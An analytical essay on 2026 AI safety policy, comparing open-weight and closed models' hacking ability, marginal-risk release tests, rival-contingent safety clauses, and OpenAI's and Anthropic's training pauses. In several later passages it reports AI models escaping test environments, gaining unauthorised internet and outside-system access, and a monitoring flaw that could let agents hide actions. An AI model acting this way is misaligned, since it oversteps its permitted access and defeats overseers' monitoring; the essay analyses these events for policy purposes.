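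GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined measure and puts the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which points to early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Five months is therefore a low estimate of how long an equivalent without safeguards took to appear.

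### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found in public records that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this class, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

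After a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch and everyone who runs the software has to install it, so certainly fewer flaws had stopped being a threat by September than had been found. To judge what the head start achieved, we would need to know how many of the serious flaws had a patch on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, and what share of affected computers had installed it by then.

Mythos Preview's abilities may not fully explain the flaws that participants found. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the project had used before. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages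 in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious, both of which save human time.

Even with these doubts, the interval was probably better used than OpenAI's with DALL-E 2. A patched flaw stays patched whichever model an attacker uses, so the patching also protects people against models from less careful developers. The restriction also kept most attackers from using Mythos Preview to write exploits automatically, the task where its lead was clearest, while flaws were being patched.

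### The general release

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. CyberScoop reports that it was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but sent questions on a few topics, including cybersecurity and biology, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Neither Anthropic's testers nor outside testers found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats all the safeguards. Anthropic later invited security researchers to report ways around the safeguards and proposed a common scale for rating how serious each one is.

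This arrangement lets most people use the stronger model for most things while withholding the capabilities that worried Anthropic. It also inconveniences defenders outside the trusted programme, whose questions resemble an attacker's. They also have a reason to try GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that it can help them.

Within days the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that by the end of June it was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 400. GLM-5.2 may have gained users because Fable 5 was unavailable, but it was also cheap, and inexpensive Chinese models were already gaining American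 customers. Weekly usage figures for former Fable 5 users would show how many moved to GLM-5.2 and how many went back to an older Claude.

### How far open-weight models lag

A company that keeps its best model closed or withholds it can expect an open-weight model to match it after roughly the usual lag between closed and open models. Several groups have measured that lag by matching each open model to an earlier closed model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, while Epoch AI has also measured general ability.

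| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

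These figures show no clear trend. AISI's figure for the lag in hacking shrank, Epoch AI's for general ability grew slightly, and Barry's comes from a different set of tests. Together they support expecting a lag of roughly three to ten months, with hacking towards the longer end.

The average lag can also hide sudden jumps. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. The new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores at exploiting flaws about two months after GLM-5.2 came out, and Z.ai says this ability developed faster than it had expected. If Z.ai's account is right, a developer can give a model dangerous skills without the expense of training a new base, and defenders who rely on the average lag could be unprepared.

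Open models are often cheaper too. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was worse at the attack, but for tasks it can do, an attacker could afford many more attempts with it. The replacement rate r can be above 1 in such cases, because attackers use the substitute more than they used the original.

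### Whether American companies should publish weights too

Supporters of open-weight releases often argue that if American firms don't publish their models, Chinese ones will become the standard that everyone else builds on. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, OpenAI had not published an open-weight language model since GPT-2. Altman then said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and Altman welcomed the prospect of people building on open models created in the United States.

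They didn't keep the lead for long. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026 (CAISI 2026). One release isn't a fair test of the claim, since an American company that published its best model every few months might keep the lead longer. But to set the standard, a company would have to keep publishing models near the frontier, where the danger is greatest.

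The claim is also mostly about commercial and political influence, and it gives much weaker support to the idea that publishing reduces harm. An American open-weight model might win over businesses that would otherwise have used GLM-5.3, but it would displace very little harmful use, because attackers will pick whichever model is most useful for attacks. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can also undo its refusal training. OpenAI removed some dangerous material from the training data of its open models, which is harder to reverse, but someone who wants that material can use another model.

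At least one rival developer has shown some care. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with tiered access and delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters' Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before. This caution may partly reflect the influence that Amodei hopes for. But two weeks is very little time to patch software, and once the weights were public, users could run the model without Z.ai's hosted safeguards.

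### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The usual test for whether to release a model is its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. A group led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani proposed this test for open-weight models in 2024 and criticized studies of misuse for seldom making the comparison. The test is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if the model only explains what library books already explain.

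OpenAI researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and compared it with open models already available. They concluded that it might be slightly more capable in biology than those models but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier.

How much a release adds depends on the baseline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, so Kimi K3 adds nothing compared with them. But the public versions of those models have safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. GLM-5.2, the best unguarded model of the time, is the fairer baseline. On average GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and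 Kimi K3 reached step 17, so Kimi K3 did add something.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. This result is good evidence about Kimi K3 but much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which came out a few weeks later and was tested separately by both Anthropic and CAISI.

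A more serious problem arises when many companies use the test one after another. Suppose each of them will release a model if it raises the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack by no more than 2 percentage points, and the chance starts at 1%. The first release raises it to 3%. The next company measures from 3% and raises it to 5%. After five releases the chance is 11%, and every company has passed its own test, although none of them would have approved a single increase from 1% to 11%. Each release raises the baseline and, with open weights, nothing can lower it again.

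Something like this could happen with hacking. On a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, a modest step. GLM-5.3 then went further. A company that now wants to publish weights with the same abilities as GLM-5.3 can truthfully say that its release would add almost nothing, and so can the next company. They are like Parfit's two gunmen, each of whom can point to the other's shot.

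When companies judge how much risk a release would add, they can also take into account models they only expect others to release. If two developers each expect the other to publish a similar model within three months, both can conclude that their own release adds only three months of risk. Both will then publish, making the forecast come true.

One remedy is to also set a fixed limit, either on the increase in risk since before any of these models existed or on the total risk. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss included such a limit. The company checked whether the maliciously trained model reached "High" capability, as defined in its own safety policy, and found that it did not. The drawback of a fixed limit is that a company will sometimes withhold a model that people can easily replace, which deprives users of its benefits and prevents little harm. This is easier to justify for an open-weight model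 than for a closed one, which the company can withdraw if it has misjudged the baseline.

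## Training pauses and safety policies that depend on rivals

A fixed limit on risk works only if a company keeps to it while less careful rivals press ahead. Anthropic set itself limits of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, until they were in place.

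### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The promise always had an exception for rivals. In 2023 it covered only an emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge publicly how large the total risk was and press the US government to act.

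Version 3, from 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise and kept only a duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead. Under the policy's appendix, the company must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. This resembles the last step of Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies use up their lead on alignment research. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's usable lead will be less than a month, the policy would require a pause of a few weeks at most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

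Anthropic said in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the version of the displacement argument in which restraint makes things worse. Anthropic gave up the promise because of what rivals might do in future, and conceded that the situation had not yet arisen.

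Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. The first was that the danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

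Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a clear line, other companies and governments would see the danger and act together, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might not be able to provide the safeguards needed at the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which says its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

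That last reason is the most persuasive. If a company can keep a promise only by stopping indefinitely, it will be tempted to redefine the safeguards until they are easy to meet. Anthropic says it could have done this, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Rewriting a promise in advance is also more honest than rewriting it on the day it would take effect.

But the promise was valuable because it would have applied when stopping was expensive. In the LessWrong scenario, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion in value for each day of a pause. A loss that large would make a pause hard to sustain, but it would also convince outsiders that the company believed its own warnings. By changing the policy first, Anthropic lost the chance to find out how rivals and governments would respond to a leading company that stopped because its own rules required it. The new policy is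 ambiguous too, because it's hard to judge how long a lead is or how strong a safety argument has to be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to Time magazine, saying it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the magazine he worried that without clear lines the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

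Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks from its models, in which it must discuss any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic is candid about the gaps, the public could learn from these reports how much safety the company gives up because of competition.

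The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an April update made clear that the company "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Later that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports, but neither change restored the duty to pause.

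### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

Anthropic credits its policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This is better evidence for the race to the top than most, because the policies were public and dated. But both companies also added conditions about rivals to versions published after Anthropic had widened its own exception. Companies that imitate one another's safety policies can also imitate the exceptions, though the order of publication doesn't prove that these two copied Anthropic's.

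In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that some protections lose much of their value to society unless every developer of equally dangerous models adopts them. It presented these protections as recommendations for the industry, and said its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". For example, if a spy agency can steal an equally capable model from a badly protected company, Google does little for the public by guarding its own more closely.

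OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025 and has more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also tell the public about the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

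The three companies' policies let rivals' actions affect whether Anthropic has a duty to delay, how strong OpenAI's safeguards are, and whether Google DeepMind adopts certain protections at all. OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of the three, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

### How the clauses can loosen one another

Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. The first company uses a clause like OpenAI's to lower its rate to 90%, which is still far better than the fourth company's. The second, which has a policy like Google DeepMind's, sees that two of the four companies now block less than 99%, and lowers its rate to 90% as well. The third concludes that anyone it refuses can easily go elsewhere, and does the same.

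All three companies now let through ten times as many dangerous requests as before, and none has broken its policy. If the newcomer then fixes its model so that it blocks 95% of these requests, the original three become the less careful suppliers, and the newcomer can cite them to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

This is the rising baseline problem, applied to safeguards instead of releases. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival keeps its standard from falling to the rival's level, but still ties it to the weakest standard on the market. Anthropic dropped its promise so that the least careful developers would not set the pace, but a clause like OpenAI's lets them influence everyone's safeguards.

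The clauses can also have an effect before anyone uses them. A company that expects its rivals to relax their safety policies in response loses less by relaxing its own first, because customers won't be able to find a much safer product elsewhere. Regulators may also find it harder to single out the company once the others have followed.

Conditional policies could also raise standards in the same way. If most developers adopted strong protections, Google DeepMind would lose its stated reason for holding back. The higher standards are more likely to last if companies can see what the others are doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company could make its clause safer by letting a government testing institute decide whether a rival has created a new danger. It could also promise to restore its safeguards once the rival improves, and to always keep the protections that work even when others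 lack them.

### OpenAI slows down in August and September

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed development of a forthcoming model, Astra, under a policy with a fixed limit. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown until OpenAI had the right safeguards. In July, some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in that incident.

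OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

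OpenAI used the pause to separate risky work from the internet and to extend its automated monitoring of its models. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. The monitoring still requires that extra computing power after training resumes, and a rival that monitors less can use the same amount to make its models more capable.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI's product work, most releases and most research continued. It also reports that outside researchers doubted whether one lab could change much by slowing down on its own.

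Anthropic didn't join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had published a report and said that, with the safeguards described there, it didn't need to pause its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. If its safeguards really were better, it was right not to copy the pause, because what matters is whether a company's precautions keep up with its models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that labs should give themselves enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, rather than all wait for a fixed period.

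OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused, and several of its senior safety staff had recently gone. The displacement argument tends to leave out the risk that a company that keeps racing will lose the people it needs to win.

By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. On 20 September OpenAI paused alone, halting training of its most capable models after one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

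On 28 September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it fixed the flaws they found. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two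 groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked this. Outsiders therefore had only OpenAI's own statements as evidence that it had met its condition for resuming.

Neither Reuters nor Beaumont mentions a rival that stopped training during those 11 days. Leading companies were calling for a general slowdown, and executives were due to meet President Trump on 29 September, but such talk doesn't delay a training run. There is also no evidence that a rival sped up. Eleven days is too short for an outsider to notice either reaction, because companies plan large training runs months ahead and seldom announce when they start.

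The August pause is better evidence about commitments than about displacement. OpenAI had promised to act when a model reached a certain level of danger, and it did so even though its main rival saw no need to. This counts against the claim that competition makes such promises worthless, but only modestly, because the pause was short and partial and OpenAI has said it is rewriting the framework.

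### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could first improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text and other data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision.

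At the same time, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the pretraining delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

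Nine months after dropping its promise to pause when safeguards fell short, Anthropic decided that its safeguards fell short and paused part of its work. Amodei's reason was close to the old policy's condition for pausing. He wrote that the next generation of models called for a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. But the old promise applied to all future models, while this pause is a voluntary decision that so far covers only one, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

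Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover, somebody would probably blow the whistle. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company could settle the question if they could see when Anthropic had originally planned to start the run and what it did with the computers in the meantime.

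Less pressure from rivals may also have made it easier for Anthropic to wait. RogerDearnaley, a third commenter, argued that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because it had become harder to train on the outputs of American models. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, though its largest run was on hold for longer. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's delay shows that a company is more willing to slow down when its rivals have already done so, even without an agreement. The delay would then be weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were pulling ahead.

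OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). By early December it was too soon to tell whether any rival would do more, because the delay had weeks left and a company that wanted to match it would need time to change its plans. If another company postponed a large run or adopted a waiting period before a law required it, that would be evidence of Anthropic's influence. If rivals brought their own runs forward to take advantage of the gap, that would support the displacement argument. Either response would be easiest to detect from the dates on which the companies had planned to start training, which outside evaluators could record in confidence.

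### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The median estimate for the postponed pretraining run is two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would delay those capabilities much more if Anthropic kept it up for every new model.

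In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, which comes later still. The superintelligence figures in this table are theirs, and the rest are Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
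| 14-day wait after each new model | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
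| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The postponed run has so little effect because the delay happens only once and Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better training methods, and the computers reserved for the run can do other work. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November. The new model arrives later than planned but is better than it would have been, which makes up for much of the lost time.

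A waiting period applies each time a company trains a better model. It slows the process that the AI Futures Project expects to drive most future progress, in which each model helps researchers build the next. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If new models are that useful for research, a company gives up some progress by leaving its best one unused.

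As a made-up example, suppose each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait for a new model, they keep using the older one and do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait delays them by about 2.3 days. If there are six new models before AI can do all AI research, the total delay is 14 days. Later milestones come after more new models, which is probably why the table shows longer delays for them.

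The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reached a much higher figure more simply. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he multiplied 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days, and still found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He was deliberately generous to Anthropic, assuming that it would make no progress during each wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the real delay would be shorter because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

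All these estimates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Near the bottom of that range, a new model adds little to the research, so a company loses little by waiting to use it. The estimates also assume that the company follows the rule throughout a period of very rapid progress, when breaking it would be most tempting.

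The figures also don't show how much later the world would reach each milestone if Anthropic waited alone. If a rival is two weeks behind and doesn't wait, a four-week delay at Anthropic means the rival gets there first, and the world reaches the milestone only two weeks later. Gould and Bostock conclude that even the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

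A delay can still be useful if it barely changes the date. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. If it succeeds, the model will be safer for as long as it exists. The estimate of two to three days measures lost progress on capabilities and doesn't include this benefit. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know which safeguards Anthropic had in January that it had lacked in November, and whether it would have built them as quickly without the pause.

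### The employees' request

In July 2026, before any of these pauses, people who work at AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing everyone down together. More than 1,100 of them, including leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Both companies endorsed it, and Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had joined in.

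The signatories' request addresses the weakness of every policy and pause described here. A company that fears rivals will overtake it can delay only briefly, and it can't easily check whether they are delaying too. In Gan's model of three labs, a rule that slows them all reduces the probability of catastrophe far more than one lab slowing down alone. Enforcing such a rule would require a way to detect large training runs and an authority able to stop them. The companies' clauses about rivals would then matter less, because a company would have no legal right to relax its precautions just because another had.

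Endorsing a statement commits a company to very little, however, and the companies preferred the word "pacing", which doesn't specify a speed. A company would show more commitment by accepting a specific limit before knowing whether it would be ahead or behind when the limit took effect. Amodei's proposed waiting period is specific enough to serve as a test. If OpenAI and Google supported making it law, each would be agreeing not to use its best model in its own research for two or three months at a time.

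The AI Daily Brief notes that days before the July statement, almost all the large technology companies had also signed a public letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. Such protection could make a common slowdown harder. Governments can protect open-weight models and still limit how fast companies train new ones, but only if the limits also apply to developers who publish their weights. If those developers were exempt, they would take the place of everyone who had agreed to wait.
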